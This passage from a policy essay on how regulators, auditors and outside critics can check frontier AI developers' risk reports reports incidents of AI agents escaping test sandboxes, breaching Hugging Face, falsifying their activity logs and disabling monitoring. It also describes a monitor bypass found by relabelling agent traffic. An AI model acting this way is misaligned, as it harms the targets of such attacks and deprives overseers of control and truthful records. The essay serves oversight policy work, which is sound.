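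An insurance supervisor's regular reviews are a kind of patrol, whereas publishing risk reports sets up a fire alarm. The theory therefore supports the claim that outsiders can save a regulator inspection time. But a fire alarm works best when the people affected know they have been hurt, as a company does when it loses a licence. A badly supported claim about biological weapons may hurt nobody for years, and then hurt people who never heard of the report, so until then the regulator depends on volunteers to raise the alarm.

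Someone also has to respond when critics raise an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) argue that good procedures can reduce but not remove the need for legislators to intervene. They add that political scientists know far less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures.

An AI regulator also has to judge the complaint. If the developer told the statistician that its 200 attempts were unusually difficult, an official without statistical training might accept that answer, even though harder attempts don't reduce the uncertainty of a small sample. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes some scholars who equated delegating decisions to experts with giving up control, and others who assumed that oversight solved the problem. For AI, whether oversight works depends partly on whether the regulator's staff can learn from the complaints they receive.

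### How often companies respond

The best evidence on the later steps comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had acted on the findings.

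| Stage of the study | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86 per cent) |

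A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received such a response. Policymakers did little better, as the study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy and only one case involved binding action.

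The 86 per cent figure may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company might fix a problem quietly, perhaps to avoid advertising a weakness, or announce a fix without crediting the evaluator. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the other 77 would be 43 per cent of the significant findings. Casper and his co-authors conclude, with suitable caution, that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that others can attribute and verify.

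A company that fixes a weakness without disclosing the fix also leaves the next reviewer unable to tell whether the weakness still exists. The study's definition could err in the other direction too, because a company can document a measure that does not work.

The study covers test results, so it does not measure how often companies answer criticism of a risk report's reasoning. Correcting a report may take less work than changing a model, which could make companies more willing to do it. However, companies can more easily ignore a complaint about a paragraph than a demonstration that a safeguard fails.

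### How the Hugging Face breach became public

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a far more serious failure than an overconfident percentage, so the authorities should have found it easier to act. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. On 16 July it announced the attack, which it suspected was the work of an AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was until the following week, according to WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press story. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible.

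The alarm thus came from a victim with a capable security team, and close reading of risk reports played no known part. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that no law required developers to tell the public about such incidents. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. KQED warned that other companies' silence did not mean they had no incidents to disclose, and Meta later reported one.

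*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. None of the incidents became public through mandatory reporting rules, although several jurisdictions already had them.

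### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident" and requires developers to report them to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, within 15 days. According to the National Law Review, they have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
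- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

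At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported his statement in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A Cal OES spokesperson added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

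The breach caused no known death or injury and far less than a billion dollars in damage, so Snow was clearly right about the first three kinds, but the fourth is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED wrote that it did. According to Mission Local, METR later reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception to evade monitoring, and Cal OES might reply that it did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

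Neither of the office's statements, as Mission Local reported them, explains how it interpreted the fourth kind. METR published its findings after the hearing, so the office also had a good reason to look again. A regulator that relies on outsiders should publish its reasons for deciding that an incident falls below the threshold, because otherwise outsiders cannot challenge the decision. Cal OES's annual report to the legislature covers incidents that the office has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Unless the office reviews the breach anyway, the first report might leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

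Few people now defend the threshold. In August OpenAI itself asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. GovAI would also include near misses and incidents during companies' internal use. One year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues concluded that California still had to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined Cal OES.

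### What the EU and the outside investigators learned

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the brief does not describe what the company told them. EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notice, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The public cannot compare OpenAI's notice with the reports that outside investigators published later, although the Commission could.

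METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI gave them access. They could study the agents' actions between 26 June and 13 July, and established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine three matters.

- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards against such an incident
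- The extent of its security failures
- How well it investigated the incident and fixed the problems

The public therefore learned much about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped them sooner. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' report but said it hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. The investigators disclosed these limits, so readers at least knew which questions remained open.

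A regulator would want to answer the questions OpenAI excluded, because they concern the company's responsibility. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Such a rule would help answer them only if the company could not choose which dates and questions to leave out.

### The Attorney General's powers

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could investigate without OpenAI's agreement. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around the start of October. The California Department of Justice also invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to contact it (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Outsiders could now take their evidence to an authority able to demand documents and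 go to court.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53, so that law's reporting threshold did not prevent the state from acting. Bonta calls the breach the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has yet to rule on the allegations.

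Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that he seeks secure test environments, monitoring systems and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The court may count violations differently, but an order to change its practices would probably still be the greater threat to the company.

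SB 53 allows larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The California Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the law has fire-alarm oversight but no police-patrol oversight.

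A critic who wants the Attorney General to use SB 53 should therefore look for a violation, not just a weak argument. The law requires companies to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statistician might have a case if the 95 per cent figure was important and the developer knew it was unsupported. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has identified, even a substantial one, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

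### Panel alerts, public reports and whistleblowers

In the EU, a critic can try to persuade the scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons, but the Office does not have to act on it. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain about its developer, but gives academics and civil society groups no such right.

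The panel would be most helpful to an office short of specialists, because panel members can judge a technical criticism before it reaches an official. But they are busy and have other jobs. If they rejected a criticism without giving reasons, the critic would be no better off than with a regulator that never replied.

California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The report must give the date, describe the incident briefly and explain why it qualifies, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's. Hugging Face could have used this channel in July, but it did not yet know whose model had attacked it, let alone whether that model had deceived its developer.

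A whistleblower can reveal what outsiders cannot see, such as what OpenAI's managers knew in May. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found the same evidence while repairing a server might not qualify.

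The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also notes that outside evaluators have no protection against retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. Employees are protected only if the danger they report meets the law's high threshold for catastrophe or they can point to a violation. An employee worried about the early signs of an incident like the Hugging Face breach might struggle to show either. The institute adds that it is unclear what consequences incident reports will have once they reach Cal OES.

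| Channel | Who can start it | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | The Attorney General, often after a tip | Answer a subpoena and obey any court order | Slow, and a weak argument is not a violation |
| EU scientific panel | The panel | Nothing until the AI Office acts | Critics must first persuade the panel |
| Public report to Cal OES | Anyone | Nothing until an authority acts | Narrow threshold, and review is optional |
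| Whistleblowing in California | Some employees | Refrain from retaliation | Excludes outside evaluators |
| Duty to publish replies | Anyone, if the regulator accepts the criticism | Reply in public by a deadline | Replies may be empty |

### A duty to publish replies

The last channel in the table, which is still a proposal, would require the developer to answer the statistician without anyone first proving that it had broken the law. Air and rail safety in the United States offer a precedent. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. However, the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the board addresses to it, and must explain any refusal. The board then rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable, which discourages empty replies.

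A rule for AI developers could work in much the same way. The regulator would forward criticisms that raise real doubt about an important claim. The developer would have to respond publicly to each one, either accepting it and saying what it has changed, or explaining why it disagrees. If its answer depended on confidential evidence, it would give that evidence to the regulator, which would tell the public whether the evidence resolved the criticism.

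The work should be manageable. The Belfer Center's 211 adverse findings cover 42 months, or about five a month for the whole industry. Criticism of risk reports would add to this, and a right to a reply might attract many more complaints. The regulator would still need an official or panel member with the expertise to reject trivial ones, but one such person could screen complaints from many critics.

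Two recent proposals would build some of this accountability into reviews by evaluators with access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) would give the full findings, including confidential material, to both the company and the body that oversees the evaluators, so that the company is accountable for correcting faults. The public would get a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours detailed public reports because they help readers judge whether the developer's proposed actions deal with the problem. A reader who saw only the developer's promise to "improve monitoring" could not tell whether it answered the criticism.

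### Whether criticism discourages disclosure

All these channels give developers a reason to publish less, as OpenAI's case shows. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that candid disclosures would be used as evidence against it. DeepMind's outside reviewers had a milder version of this worry about their own criticism.

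One option is to make disclosure compulsory, so that a company cannot avoid criticism by staying silent. This works well for sample sizes and failed tests, because a regulator can spot when they are missing, but less well for problems that a company could avoid finding by not looking for them.

Companies that stay silent also run a risk, because others may reveal an incident first. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, and Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May that the company had not disclosed. Bonta's complaint also criticises OpenAI's lack of transparency. OpenAI made its October disclosure after he had opened his investigation, so the threat of legal action did not stop it from disclosing. This is only weak evidence that such threats don't deter disclosure, since a company under investigation may choose to publish what it expects the authorities to find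 anyway.

GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. An authority might promise not to use a prompt report as evidence when seeking penalties, but keep the right to order repairs and to prosecute misconduct it could prove by other means. American insurance law has a similar rule, which keeps ORSAs out of private lawsuits but lets regulators use them in regulatory action. If a safe harbour excused the misconduct as well, a careless developer could escape liability just by reporting it. The protection should also lapse if the developer left out something important.

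Evaluators can be deterred too, because one that publishes a harsh finding may not be invited back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, with potential conflicts of interest. Some agreements include an exit clause, which lets a developer stop publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that such clauses may persuade more companies to take part but also let them block adverse findings. A regulator that accepts an exit clause could require the developer to announce that it has used the clause and send the regulator the unpublished findings.

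## Dividing the work between the public, auditors and the regulator

Financial auditors inspect a company's private records and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the records. Private experts could similarly have confidential access to an AI developer and report their conclusions to the regulator and the public. This would address the main objection from insurance supervision, that outsiders see too little, without requiring the government to employ all the experts. But someone would still have to choose and pay the auditors and judge their work.

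### What a frontier AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out how such audits could work. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluation organisations, which have a stake in the proposal because they would probably carry out some of the audits. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

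The auditor would examine the whole company, because a risk report makes claims about the whole company and an audit of one product cannot confirm them. Even an accurate finding about one system can mislead. A public chatbot might be well controlled while staff use an internal version with far wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might protect its public service well but guard its model weights badly, and someone who stole the weights could run the model with none of the safeguards.

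The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
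| 2. Moderate | Months | Also decision records, samples of logs, and staff from several teams | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the models' internal workings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, and facilities inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

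The costs are rough estimates. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible.

A developer might claim, for example, that its monitor catches at least 95 per cent of sabotage attempts. At level 1, the auditor would read the company's account of the test and largely take its word that the test happened as described. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the 200 attempts in the test and confirm that the company actually uses the monitor it tested. At level 3, the auditor could watch for training code that bypasses the monitor. At level 4, but not below it, the auditor would expect to catch even a small system that the company ran in secret with the monitor switched off.

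The proposal cites METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report as an example of level 1. That review led Anthropic to correct a mistaken answer about training, so even limited audits can be useful. But the correction depended on Anthropic investigating when METR asked for details, and a level 1 auditor has little protection against a company that won't investigate.

Outside evaluations also differ in how much of the model evaluators can examine, and for how long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access: querying the model, also seeing some of its internal workings, and seeing all of them and being able to retrain it. They suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update, and that the highest might suit a model whose release depends on the result. Apollo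 Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator who reads that outsiders tested a model should therefore ask how much access and time they had.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some faults are very hard to find from documents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the system monitored only traffic it identified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting made the system label an agent's traffic as something else, so the traffic went unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in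 less than a day.

The paper recommends that embedded evaluators examine at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models are aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. They could ask for more, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. They would work at the developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

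Short visits have limits. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but needed six. Even then, they could not query the model involved and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

An evaluator who found a serious fault would report it to a senior employee responsible for safety. If the company did not deal with it adequately, the evaluator would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The evaluator would go to government only with particularly serious concerns that the board had also failed to resolve. The paper recommends starting without this last step and treats it as a priority for later, because developers may be less willing to volunteer if evaluators can report them to government. It does not specify how serious a concern must be to move up a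 level.

Under this order, a regulator would hear about a fault only after the company had failed twice to deal with it. That delay may be acceptable for a gap in monitoring, but not for a dangerous model that customers will receive next week. The agreement should let evaluators report an imminent danger directly to the authorities.

The paper points out that other industries already host inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners have a permanent presence at the largest banks. These precedents are good evidence that companies can tolerate outsiders on the premises, but weaker evidence that private evaluators without legal powers would achieve as much, because the inspectors and examiners work for the government.

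### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, according to the text quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that requires companies to publish a safety framework. Passing the audit does not show that a company's risk report is sound.

California started with the auditors, enacting two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a version of the bill from before it passed, in which a new state commission would write two kinds of standard. Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system meets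 the minimum that state law requires. Verification organisations, which the committee calls "super-auditors", could also judge whether a system goes well beyond that minimum. The committee's summary of the bill lists no requirement that developers hire either.

Governor Newsom sped up this work on 18 September with an executive order. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The July version of SB 813 gave the job of setting the criteria to the new commission, which did not have to exist until 1 July 2027, so the signed act may differ from that version and is the safer source for details.

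The order also called for advice on whether to require verification organisations on site at frontier developers, outside verification of companies' safety filings, and an emergency kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that outside audits and a kill switch were both in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

The advice, which Newsom released on 18 November, would give auditors a much larger role. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a model to stop immediately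 if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and the developer could challenge the order in court. But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that the proposals are not binding until the legislature acts. Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December.

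The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would also license verification organisations. They would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, a harder question than whether the company follows it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Neither is a neutral observer, since Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, and Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations.

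Under the law in November, a regulator could rely on a compliance audit in Illinois and on unfinished rules for auditors in California. Most of evaluators' deep access was still voluntary.

### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Philanthropists and the developers themselves fund most AI evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up approving whatever they are shown, as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It proposes several conditions to prevent this.

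- Lead auditors hold no direct financial stake in the company.
- Payment does not depend on the result.
- Auditing firms keep audits separate from consulting.
- Staff wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.
- At level 3 and above, the money comes from someone other than the company.

In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if more than 10 or 15 per cent of its income comes from a single client. This limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are only about ten frontier developers, and an auditor with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent. The proposal suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of work.

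Insurers could pay the auditors instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost ten times that limit or a thousand. The regulator would avoid this problem if it paid auditors from a levy on the industry. California's advisers recommended a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, but the money would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and the companies would still pay the auditors.

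Changing who pays auditors would not be enough, because they can also depend on companies for access. METR does not charge for its reviews, but Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. An auditor with a guaranteed next assignment and a legal right of access would have much less reason to soften a finding.

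Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator, which would read the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. The review would cover the report's rigour, its redactions and any disagreement with its key claims. This would make reviews like METR's compulsory, and the evaluator could publish its concerns about the company's conduct. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and if it disliked a review, it could look for a more agreeable evaluator next time. A regulator that adopted the proposal should choose the evaluator itself, or at least require the company to explain any change of evaluator.

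### How many qualified auditors there are

Freedman and Hadfield argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the technical expertise needed. They think the missing part is a system that requires and rewards its use. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives reasons to doubt that there is enough talent. It estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff, but they work for a government.

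If five developers each hosted two embedded evaluators for each of the three areas recommended above, they would need 30 people, or between two-fifths and four-fifths of METR's and Apollo's combined staff on those estimates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that evaluation organizations may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing. Rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to their hosts would require still more people.

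The supply of qualified auditors can grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, including graduate students, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists for particular parts of the work. This is more promising than expecting existing organisations to expand indefinitely, because many people at universities have the technical skills. Compulsory audits would also give firms a reason to hire. But if the law requires more audits than qualified people can do, some auditors will do less thorough work, and new firms may offer better pay to recruit experts from the EU AI Office, which would not increase the total number of experts.

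Fear of lawsuits could make the shortage of auditors worst for the most dangerous systems, where audits matter most. An auditor has far less money than the company it examines, and the company might sue over a finding that hurt its share price, so the auditor could reasonably decline to examine those systems. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns against rules that would leave nobody liable for a harm the audit should have caught.

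### Who checks the auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI. It would set standards, withdraw credentials from bad auditors, and sometimes have a second auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit. Repeating audits is the best of these checks. If two teams see the same evidence and reach different conclusions about a developer's safeguards, either one team has made a mistake or the evidence does not settle the question, and the public would want to know in either case.

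The July version of SB 813 would have given some of this job to the commission, which would have written the procedures for suspending an auditor for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a material misstatement in a report. Two of its seven members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and only one would have needed experience in AI safety research. The others would have represented civil society, workers, the state's accountancy board and the Attorney General. The members could have recognised a conflict of interest, but most could not have judged whether an auditor had tested a monitor properly. The commission could have consulted auditors for help with technical questions, but it would then have relied on the profession it was supposed to judge.

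Cotra argues that publishing the evidence behind an audit lets other experts check the auditor too. That doesn't help when the company has redacted the most informative evidence. Someone in government then has to read and understand the full version, so the regulator still needs some expertise, though less than it would without auditors.

### The smallest staff that could use their work

How small could that expert staff be? In the following illustration, every workload figure is an assumption.

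- Five developers each produce four audit reports a year. Reading and following up one report takes a specialist two weeks, so 20 reports take 40 person-weeks.
- The regulator repeats parts of two audits, at ten weeks each, for another 20 person-weeks.
- Outsiders send five serious criticisms a month. Screening takes a day each, or 12 person-weeks a year.

The total is 72 person-weeks, which is less than two people's working year, but the work needs more than two people because it spans several specialties. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A regulator would need at least two specialists in each area, or eight in all, because one may be ill or may have worked for the company under review. A statistician and three lawyers or investigators would bring the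 staff to twelve.

The regulator's minimum size therefore depends more on how many fields it must cover than on how much it must read. Auditors could save it a great deal of labour, but with fewer than about a dozen experts it could not question an audit in every field. Emergencies require a similar number. If companies had to report critical incidents within 48 hours and the state could shut down a model, as California's advisers recommend, officials might have a day to decide whether the evidence was compelling and could not wait for an auditor's quarterly report. A regulator that has no auditors to rely on, or that oversees many more companies, would need more than twelve experts.

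### Assigning each question in a risk report

A regulator could divide the work by asking three things about each question a risk report raises.

1. Is the published evidence enough to answer it? If so, outside readers can do the work, and the regulator needs to check only a sample.
2. If not, would publishing the missing evidence cause serious harm? If it would not, the developer should publish it, and outside readers can then answer the question. If it would, an auditor with confidential access should examine the evidence and publish a conclusion, with as much of the reasoning as possible.
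3. Does someone need legal power to obtain the evidence or to act on the answer? If so, the regulator has to take part, whoever did the analysis.

The third test applies even when the public can answer a question, since an official may still need to enforce a correct criticism. A question may also need to be split if only part of the evidence is harmless.

| Question | Is the published evidence enough? | Would publishing the rest cause harm? | Does it need legal force? | Who should answer it |
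|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument valid? | Usually | Rarely relevant | Only to make the company reply | Outside readers |
| Are the survey data sound? | Often not | Not the form and totals, but perhaps individual answers | If the company refuses or has misled readers | Outside readers, with an auditor for the private answers |
| Do the security controls work? | No | Yes | If the company leaves a fault unrepaired | An auditor, preferably embedded |
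| Should release be delayed? | No | Partly | Yes | The regulator, using the others' findings |

Members of the public can judge whether a report's argument is valid by reading it. For example, anyone who read Anthropic's February report could have objected that AI might speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. The regulator should pay a few reviewers to cover the reports that volunteers ignore. If a report's argument is too vague to reconstruct, the regulator should send the report back to the company before an auditor reviews it.

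Anthropic's staff survey shows why some questions need to be split between the public, auditors and the regulator. Anthropic could probably have published the survey form without harm. Publishing its follow-up messages with five employees, though, could identify people and make staff less frank next time. An auditor should instead read those messages, which METR did not get to do, and report how many answers changed and why. If the published totals were seriously misleading, the Attorney General could consider whether the company had broken SB 53.

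Outsiders cannot test a developer's internal security controls, and publishing a full account of the weak points would help attackers. Testing these controls requires at least a level 2 audit, preferably by someone working inside the company, since METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the system directly. The auditor can still publish how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded, which systems it could not examine and whether the company has fixed the faults. If a serious fault remains after an agreed deadline, the auditor should report it to the regulator.

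Deciding whether to delay a release partly means judging how much risk the public should bear, and auditors have no special authority to do that. Auditors and outside readers can establish that an argument fails or that a control does not work. A public authority should then decide whether those findings justify a delay, because it answers to the people at risk and its order can bind the company. Few authorities can do this yet. The EU AI Office can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but has no general power to hold a release until it finishes its review. California's proposed shutdown power would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, so a developer's failure to show that its safeguards were adequate would probably not be enough by itself. Where no authority has the power to delay a release, the developer makes the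 decision, and reviewers should say so.

A level 2 audit takes months, so an auditor who starts when the model is finished will probably report after customers have the model. The regulator should therefore ask for the audit while the model is still in training, agree in advance which findings would justify delaying the release, and leave its own specialists enough time to question the result.
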